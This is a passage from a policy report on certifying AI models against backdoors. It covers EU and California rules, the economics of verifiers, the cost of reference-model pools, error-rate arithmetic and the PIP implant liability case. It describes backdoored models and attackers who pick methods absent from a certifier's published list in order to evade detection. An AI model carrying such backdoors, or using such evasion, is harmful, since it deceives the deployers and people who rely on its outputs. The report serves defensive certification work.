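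A provider could meet this requirement partly by searching for backdoors, but Article 15 doesn't specify a test, a list of attacks or an acceptable miss rate. Supporting technical standards could add these. Article 15's reference to third parties also fits an outsider poisoning a dataset better than a provider planting a backdoor in its own model.

A certification scheme can turn such a general requirement into tests without looking for a trigger. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes a Swiss scheme with more than 230 objectives and about 250 ways of meeting them, drawn from 38 documents on regulations and standards. The reliability tests it describes cover accuracy, noise, adversarial examples, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. These tests would probably miss the misread stop signs in Gu and colleagues' experiment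 unless a tester happened to include the yellow square.

#### Notified bodies in the EU

A national authority designates each notified body. The body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and can't sell consulting services to the provider. Most high-risk AI systems are never assessed by one, because the Act lets providers assess the systems themselves. The bank's loan classifier, for example, is high-risk because it does credit scoring, but it needs no outside assessment. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

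The assessment procedure in Annex VII of the Act gives a notified body access to the training and test data if it needs them for its work. The notified body can also run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But under the text adopted in 2024, it can get the trained model and its weights only by a reasoned request, after it has tried all other reasonable means of checking compliance. That order is inconvenient for backdoor testing, because a certifier usually needs the weights first. A notified body would have to argue each time that nothing else could reveal a backdoor, and it would have a good case because backdoored models easily pass ordinary tests.

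The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements behind these assessments to 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Biometric Update, neither BSI nor DEKRA had announced being designated a notified body under the Act when BSI launched its biometric scheme in October 2026. Until BSI is designated, its service can only help providers prepare for the formal assessment.

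#### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under the first, SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. The organizations may charge the developer a market price, but the fee can't depend on the result. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one.

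Earlier versions of the law were much closer to a certification system. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) had private organisations certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. At first, a certified developer would have had a full defence if someone sued over harm from the model. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law includes neither protection, and an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case, so developers have less reason to pay for one.

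The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bans audits by unregistered auditors. An auditor can't examine its own work, and its report must describe any gaps in its evidence or access. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires auditors to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. This is the closest either law comes to requiring error rates, but it applies only to auditors that make such claims.

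The register's rules on auditors taking jobs with developers became weaker during drafting. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. A search of a model's weights for backdoors probably falls outside this definition. A laboratory that did only such searches might therefore not need to register, and might not qualify for designation under SB 813 either.

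#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four things:

1. technical controls that monitor its models during training and use;
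2. an internal team that checks the controls;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

The outside auditor's job is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor could do this without examining a model, by checking that the company runs a backdoor detector and follows up on alarms. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking, but not backdoors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, so they could add a backdoor test later.

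In the November opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) criticised the accord for not defining who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She added that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

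Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so her firm would probably gain customers if the accord required accreditation. Her criticism is still accurate, because the accord leaves these matters open. Accreditation would only partly solve the problem for backdoors, because accredited laboratories have no standard backdoor test to follow.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

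California's law draws on a broader proposal to divide regulation between governments and private companies. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways of achieving it. They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies accountable to the public.

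Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has promoted a similar system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers would keep technical findings separate from political decisions.

This argument has some force for backdoors, because attackers can vary a trigger much faster than a state can revise a standard. A private verifier could adopt a new detector as soon as it had measured the detector's error rates. The slow start of FIPS 140-3 shows how long a state programme can take to move to new rules.

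#### Scholl's objection

The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition would discourage verifiers from doing more than the legal minimum. Developers want fast, cheap approval, so a more thorough verifier would lose customers. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008.

Supporters of licensing reply that a verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved didn't meet the government's standard. Scholl thinks this threat is too weak. The rating agencies also had government approval, but any penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the firms. He adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few are left. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000.

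He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers. People who buy a building want it to be fire-safe, but companies that buy AI may prefer useful features to strict checks, because other people bear much of the risk.

Scholl considers random assignment as a solution, but argues that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. He also points out that in Hadfield and Clark's version, but not Fathom's, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without ending the relationship and losing its own income.

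#### How far the objection applies to backdoors

Scholl's point about customers is weaker for backdoors than for AI risks in general. A backdoor in a loan classifier or a tax-fraud detector mainly harms the organisation using it, which therefore has good reason to want a strict certifier. The point is stronger for a car's road-sign reader, where a missed backdoor could also kill people in other cars.

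The legal minimum is also easier to measure for backdoors than for "acceptable safety", which is hard to define. A government could require a verifier to miss no more than 5% of hidden models from each listed family, so a verifier that did only the minimum would still be useful. For this to work, the government would have to prepare the hidden models itself or hire someone other than the verifiers to do it.

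Random assignment could also allow some competition. An organiser could send more models to the laboratories that do best on hidden models, so a laboratory would gain business by improving its tests instead of by pleasing developers. However, ranking the laboratories would require several years of results, as would tying fees to accuracy.

California's law does little about Scholl's central point, that developers will look for the most convenient verifier. Developers still choose their verifier, and the law doesn't mention hidden models or random assignment. It does address part of the objection by banning fees that depend on the result and requiring the agency to consider conflicts of interest when suspending or ending a designation.

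### What a pool of reference models would cost

The cost of a pool depends mainly on whether the certifier can start from an existing model. The estimates below use the earlier rule of thumb of $6ND$ operations, on chips that sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. They assume that a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and that ordinary training of a small image classifier takes one chip-hour.

| Pool | Chip-hours | Cost |
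|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier: 28 models, as in mystery shopping | 100 | $250 |
| Small image classifier: 5,300 backdoored models, enough to bound the miss rate at 1% for ten families | 5,300 | $13,000 |
| Language model, 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens: 20 models from scratch | 280,000 | $700,000 |
| Language model, 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens: 20 models from scratch | 88 million | $220 million |
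| Language model, 70 billion weights: 330 fine-tuned versions of a public base, 50 million tokens each | 4,800 | $12,000 |

The last row has 300 backdoored models and 30 clean ones, which is enough to bound the miss rate at 1% for one family if the test catches every backdoor. Each model takes

$$\frac{6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{7})}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 52{,}500 \text{ seconds},$$

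or about 15 hours on one chip. In practice the training would be spread over several chips and probably run less efficiently, so the real cost could be a few times higher. The fine-tuned pool covers only backdoors added to the base, not any that the base already had.

These figures exclude storage, failed training runs, running the detectors and staff. If two engineers spend four weeks on an examination, at $5,000 a week each, their time costs $40,000, which is more than the computation for the small image classifier, even with all 5,300 backdoored models. A certificate for a small image model would therefore probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than ABI Research's figure for validating a cryptographic module.

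For a model trained from scratch, a pool of 20 matched references takes about 20 times as much computation as the model itself, and cheaper chips won't change that ratio. A developer that spent $35,000 training a 13-billion-weight model would need a $700,000 pool for the comparison. For the largest models, a certifier would probably have to rely on verified training records or on detectors that don't need matched references.

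### Who could share the cost

A certifier can reuse a pool if the next model has the same design and a similar training recipe. Products that start from the same public base model often meet both conditions. Covering ten families would take 5,300 fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-weight base and cost about $190,000. If 100 products used that base, the pool would cost $1,900 per product.

Private laboratories that compete for clients may be reluctant to pay for a pool of models that others can use. Each would prefer to wait for a competitor to train it, and a laboratory that did pay would have reason to keep the models to itself. Each laboratory might then train its own similar pool, or none might train one at all. This is a good reason for a public laboratory to train shared pools, even if private laboratories do the examinations.

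The public laboratory could prevent leaks by keeping the models on its own server and running the certifiers' detectors there, as NIST did in TrojAI. At least some hidden models should come from elsewhere, so that the certifiers don't all miss the same backdoors.

The company that made the base model could train references most cheaply, because it already has the data, code and machines. But it would then control the standard used to judge products built on its own model. It would be safer for the company to contribute money and information while the public laboratory does the training.

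Running the system also costs money. California's agency estimated that a programme for enrolling AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and that programme wouldn't have tested any models. For the same money, a public laboratory that already had the staff could train at least seven pools of 13-billion-weight models a year.

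#### Small developers

Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if assessments are too expensive. A $50,000 examination is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but 25% for one with $200,000. If large customers or a law required certificates, the smaller company might have to leave the market even if its model was clean.

A pooled fund could charge developers according to their revenue, which would help as long as enough large companies paid in. Small developers could also apply together if they used the same base model and similar recipes. A cheaper examination with looser error bounds would be reasonable for a low-risk product if the certificate stated those bounds. A sign reader for cars should not get the cheaper examination just because its developer is small, since a missed backdoor would be equally dangerous.

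In cryptography, a small company can avoid most of the cost of validation by building its product around a module that someone else has already had validated, as long as it doesn't alter the module. A fine-tuned version of a certified base model still needs its own examination, but the certifier can use the shared pool for that base.

This would make the popular base models more attractive. A small company that trained its own language model from scratch would pay the full cost of a new pool, while a competitor that fine-tuned a popular base would pay a few thousand dollars towards an existing one. More products would then depend on the same few bases, and a backdoor the certifier missed in one could affect every product built on it.

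## When a deployer has reason to trust a certificate

A deployer who relies on a certificate is making an argument with four premises:

1. The certifier is competent, so its test really has the error rates printed on the certificate.
2. The certifier is honest, so it ran the test on this model and reported the true result.
3. The certificate covers the model in use.
4. Anyone likely to attack this deployer would use a method on the certificate's list.

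If all four hold, a pass makes a backdoor less likely than it was before.

A deployer who holds the weights can check by hash that they are the ones the certifier examined. The certifier's results on hidden models are evidence that it is competent, and surprise re-checks provide evidence of its honesty. The premise about the attacker is the weakest, because no laboratory can measure what an attacker would choose to do, and the attacker can read the list before choosing. Deployers have to judge this premise from what they know about their likely attackers.

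### What a pass does to the odds

Berta and colleagues achieved a miss rate and a false alarm rate of roughly 14% each on a mixed pool that included models trained to evade their method. Suppose a test has 14% error rates of both kinds, and 1% of submitted models have a backdoor, always from a listed family. Out of 10,000 models, the test would pass 14 of the 100 backdoored ones and 8,514 of the 9,900 clean ones. A certified model would therefore have a 14 in 8,528 chance of containing a backdoor, or about 0.16%.

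The test rejects the other 86 backdoored models along with 1,386 clean ones, so only about 6% of the rejected models have a backdoor. If 20% of submitted models were backdoored, about 4% of the models that passed and about 61% of those rejected would have a backdoor.

In general,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{miss rate}}{1 - \text{false alarm rate}}.$$

With both rates at 14%, the fraction is 0.163, so a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by about six. The starting figures of 1% and 20% are illustrations, not estimates. For ordinary commercial models, the true starting figure may be far below 1%, since people have found few backdoors outside laboratories.

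The calculation changes if the attacker uses an unlisted method that the test can't see. The backdoored model then passes as often as a clean one, 86% of the time, and a pass tells the deployer nothing. If a share $u$ of attackers use such methods, the fraction in the formula becomes

$$u + (1-u) \times 0.163.$$

| Attackers using an unlisted method | Chance of a backdoor after a pass, starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
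|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.58% | 12.7% |
| 90% | 0.92% | 18.6% |
| All | 1% | 20% |

If half of the attackers use backdoors that aren't on the list, even a test that never missed a listed backdoor would lower the 12.7% only to 11.1%. The certifier would then do more good by adding backdoor families to the list than by improving the test.

Doubts about the certifier's honesty also weaken a certificate. If there is a 10% chance that the certifier passes every model without examining it, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 20% to about 6% instead of 4%. This is about as bad as 10% of attackers using backdoors that aren't on the list, but a deployer can at least collect evidence about the certifier.

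### Why reputation is weak evidence

People often trust a supplier because dissatisfied customers would have complained. But customers have nothing to complain about while a backdoor is dormant, so a careless certifier can look just like a careful one for years.

Suppose two certifiers each issue 1,000 certificates, and 1% of the models submitted to them are backdoored. One runs the test described above, and the other approves everything. Attackers use one backdoor in 20, and investigators trace half of those attacks to the model, so one backdoor in 40 is discovered. The certifier that runs the test has a 96% chance that no backdoor is discovered in a model it certified, and the one that approves everything has a 78% chance. A deployer who sees such a clean record therefore learns very little about which of the two issued the certificate.

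Economists call goods like this credence goods, a term introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). With some credence goods, such as repairs and treatments, customers can tell whether the problem went away but not what they needed. Others have a quality that is expensive to check even after purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught tuna without harming dolphins. A backdoor certificate is closer to the second kind. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market for expert services and concludes that it has no stable state without fraud.

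*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested possible remedies on 936 people who played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. The seller learned whether a buyer needed the better or the cheaper of two products, while the buyer knew only the prices. Without any rules, buyers who needed the better product got the cheaper one, which was useless to them, 53% of the time. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, the figure was 56%.

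Reputation did reduce how often sellers charged the higher price for the cheaper product, from 88% to 62%. Some sellers needed no incentive, since 27% in the version without rules gave every buyer an adequate product in all 16 rounds.

A liability rule worked much better. When sellers had to supply an adequate product, the share of buyers who chose to trade rose from 45% to 82%, though they paid somewhat higher prices and sellers still often overcharged. But the rule made it impossible to supply a useless product, whereas a real certifier who does so faces only the risk of a lawsuit.

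The buyers in this experiment also got feedback that deployers lack. In the versions without liability or recognisable sellers, 57% of buyers traded again after getting an adequate product, compared with 32% after getting a useless one. A deployer whose model has a dormant backdoor has no bad experience to react to, so reputation probably works even less well for certificates than it did in the experiment.

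### Substitutes for a track record

Deployers can distinguish a careful certifier from a careless one far better by submitting three backdoored models of their own than by relying on 1,000 certificates without a scandal. A group of hospitals, for example, could plant listed backdoors in three models and submit them as ordinary candidates. A certifier that approves everything would pass all three. If its errors are independent, a certifier that misses 14% of listed backdoors would pass all three only 0.3% of the time.

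Confirming the miss rate itself would take a trial with many more than three models. If each examination costs $50,000, even three cost $150,000, so it makes sense for deployers to share the cost or for a public body to plant the backdoors and publish the results.

Evidence that others can re-run mainly supports the premise that the certifier is honest, because matching scores show that the certifier ran the test, not that the test detects backdoors. If the certifier wants to keep some details from attackers, it could give the full record to a second laboratory.

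Agreement between certifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent passes with 14% error rates would lower a 20% chance of a backdoor to about 0.7%. But two certifiers that use the same list are both likely to miss backdoors that aren't on it, even if they run different detectors. If half of the attackers use unlisted backdoors, a second independent pass lowers the chance only from 12.7% to 11.4%.

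### Liability and the PIP breast implants

A certifier that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to be careful even if its customers can't judge its work. The best-known test of this idea is the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP claimed to fill its breast implants with an approved silicone gel, but from October 2002 it used a cheap substitute in many of them. The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body under EU law, had certified PIP's quality system and later the design of the implants.

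TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A French health agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, when PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants to an estimated 400,000 women. The company went into liquidation within weeks, so women who wanted compensation turned to the certifier.

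TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). It also called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018), and one of its lawyers suggested that claimants had made it a scapegoat because it was solvent (Euronews, 2021). This defence has some merit, since PIP committed the fraud and a court convicted its founder of deceiving TÜV as well, but a certifier that was deceived may still have ignored signs of fraud.

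#### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may break the rules, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court said notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

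National courts then reached different results. Schmitt lost her final appeal in Germany in June 2017 (case history in Bundesgerichtshof, 2016). In another case, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected the patients (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*, 2020).

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. A lower court found it liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. The question was largely settled by 2023, when the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding of fault against TÜV (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. It had deleted its purchases of the substitute from its database but left the records for the approved gel unaltered. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing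 department and missed the mismatch.

The appeals court had concluded that this mismatch called for an unannounced visit, which would certainly have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the substitute gel only when they expected an audit. The Cour de cassation accepted this reasoning but quashed the part of the judgment that held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two rulings from 2024 that also tied the certifier's liability to inspections it should have made.

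Final payments took even longer. In January 2026, a court in Toulon awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. TÜV had paid only advances until then, and the women's lawyer expected further decisions over the next two years.

#### Liability for a missed backdoor

Deployers should contract directly with the certifier, because the German ruling shows that they can't count on the developer's contract to protect them. They should also keep the certificate, the model's hash and a record of when they used the model. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) admitted the claims of 13,456 women but not those of 6,205 others whose documents didn't show that they had received the certified implant.

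The French courts blamed TÜV for overlooking a visible inconsistency. A model certifier would make a similar mistake if it accepted training records that accounted for only half of the computation the developer had paid for. But a certifier that follows its protocol and misses backdoors no more often than its published error rate has arguably done nothing wrong, so the deployer might get no compensation.

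A warranty could cover such cases by promising a fixed sum whenever a backdoor from the list is discovered. The sum would have to be large to deter carelessness by itself. If 1% of submitted models have backdoors, skipping the examination raises the chance of a backdoor in each certified model from 0.16% to 1%. If the examination costs $50,000 and every backdoor is discovered, skipping it saves the certifier money unless the warranty exceeds about $6 million. If only one in 40 is discovered, the warranty would have to exceed about $240 million.

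PIP's breast implants ruptured often enough for an agency to investigate, but a backdoor may never cause a failure that anyone notices. Liability for backdoors therefore works best when the certifier is also tested with models that have deliberately planted backdoors. For instance, a contract could make the certifier refund its fees or lose its accreditation if it passes too many of these models.

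### Certificates as a reason to stop checking

A certificate could make deployers less safe if they stop doing their own checks once they have it. The PIP case offers some indirect evidence of this risk. TÜV's certification gave the implants the European mark, which opened the way to sales in more than 60 countries, so buyers evidently relied on it. However, few clinics could have analysed the gel themselves, so the certificate may not have replaced any checks they would otherwise have made.

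The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The example supports the worry that an audit can take place without making anyone safer, but it isn't evidence that employers dropped precautions they already had.

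Whether replacing a deployer's own controls with a certificate increases risk depends largely on the attackers' methods. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored and the controls stop half of all backdoors from doing damage, whatever method the attacker used. The controls alone leave a 0.5% chance of a harmful backdoor. If every attacker uses a listed method, a certificate alone leaves a 0.16% chance, which is better than the controls alone. If half of the attackers use unlisted methods, the certificate alone leaves 0.58%, which is worse than the controls alone, while using both leaves 0.29%.

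A certificate should be one of several layers of defense, and the other layers should work against backdoors that it doesn't cover. For example, limiting what the model is allowed to do restricts the damage from any trigger. A deployer can also have a person or an unrelated model check important answers.

Some detectors examine each input as it arrives. Berta and colleagues describe one called STRIP, which alters the input in several ways and measures how much the model's answers vary. Inputs that contain a backdoor trigger tend to keep producing the same answer. STRIP might not work on semantic backdoors, since a similar detector called SCALE-UP did poorly on them when the researchers adapted it to judge whole models.

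These controls cost money every year, so deployers will be tempted to drop them, especially if nothing goes wrong. The certifier can help by making some of them a condition of the certificate.

### A hospital and a defence ministry

A hospital that wants a model to look for fractures in X-rays probably has few enemies willing to plant a backdoor in a product that many other hospitals also use. A more likely attacker might be a fraudster who wants the model to report fractures that aren't there, and who would copy a published method. The premise about listed attacks is then fairly plausible, and if the chance of a backdoor was 1% before certification, a pass lowers it to well below 1%.

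The hospital also has a strong second safeguard if a doctor reads every X-ray. It would lose that safeguard if doctors began to read only the X-rays that the model flags as suspicious. To prevent this, the hospital could have doctors read a random sample without seeing the model's answers, which would also reveal ordinary errors.

For a defence ministry that wants a model to find military vehicles in aerial photographs, the most dangerous opponent is a foreign intelligence service that can read the list of tested methods, employ cryptographers and wait years to use a backdoor. If the ministry initially puts the probability of a backdoor at 20% and thinks that nine in ten such attackers would avoid the listed methods, a pass lowers that probability only to 18.6%. It would be unreasonable to put the model into service on that basis.

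The ministry needs evidence that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. It could train the model itself on photographs it took, or require an exact replay of the supplier's training and inspect the data. It could also compare the answers of models from unrelated suppliers, and its own laboratory could test for attack families that it never publishes. A public certificate would still help the ministry reject models with crude backdoors before it spends money on these other checks.

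The hospital and the ministry should also react differently to a failed test. About 94% of the hospital's alarms would be false, and rejecting a good model could mean missed fractures, so the hospital should ask for a follow-up test before looking for another supplier. Most of the ministry's alarms would be real if the attackers used listed methods. If nine in ten attackers avoided those methods, the test would reject backdoored models only slightly more often than clean ones, and the ministry would learn little more from an alarm than from a pass.
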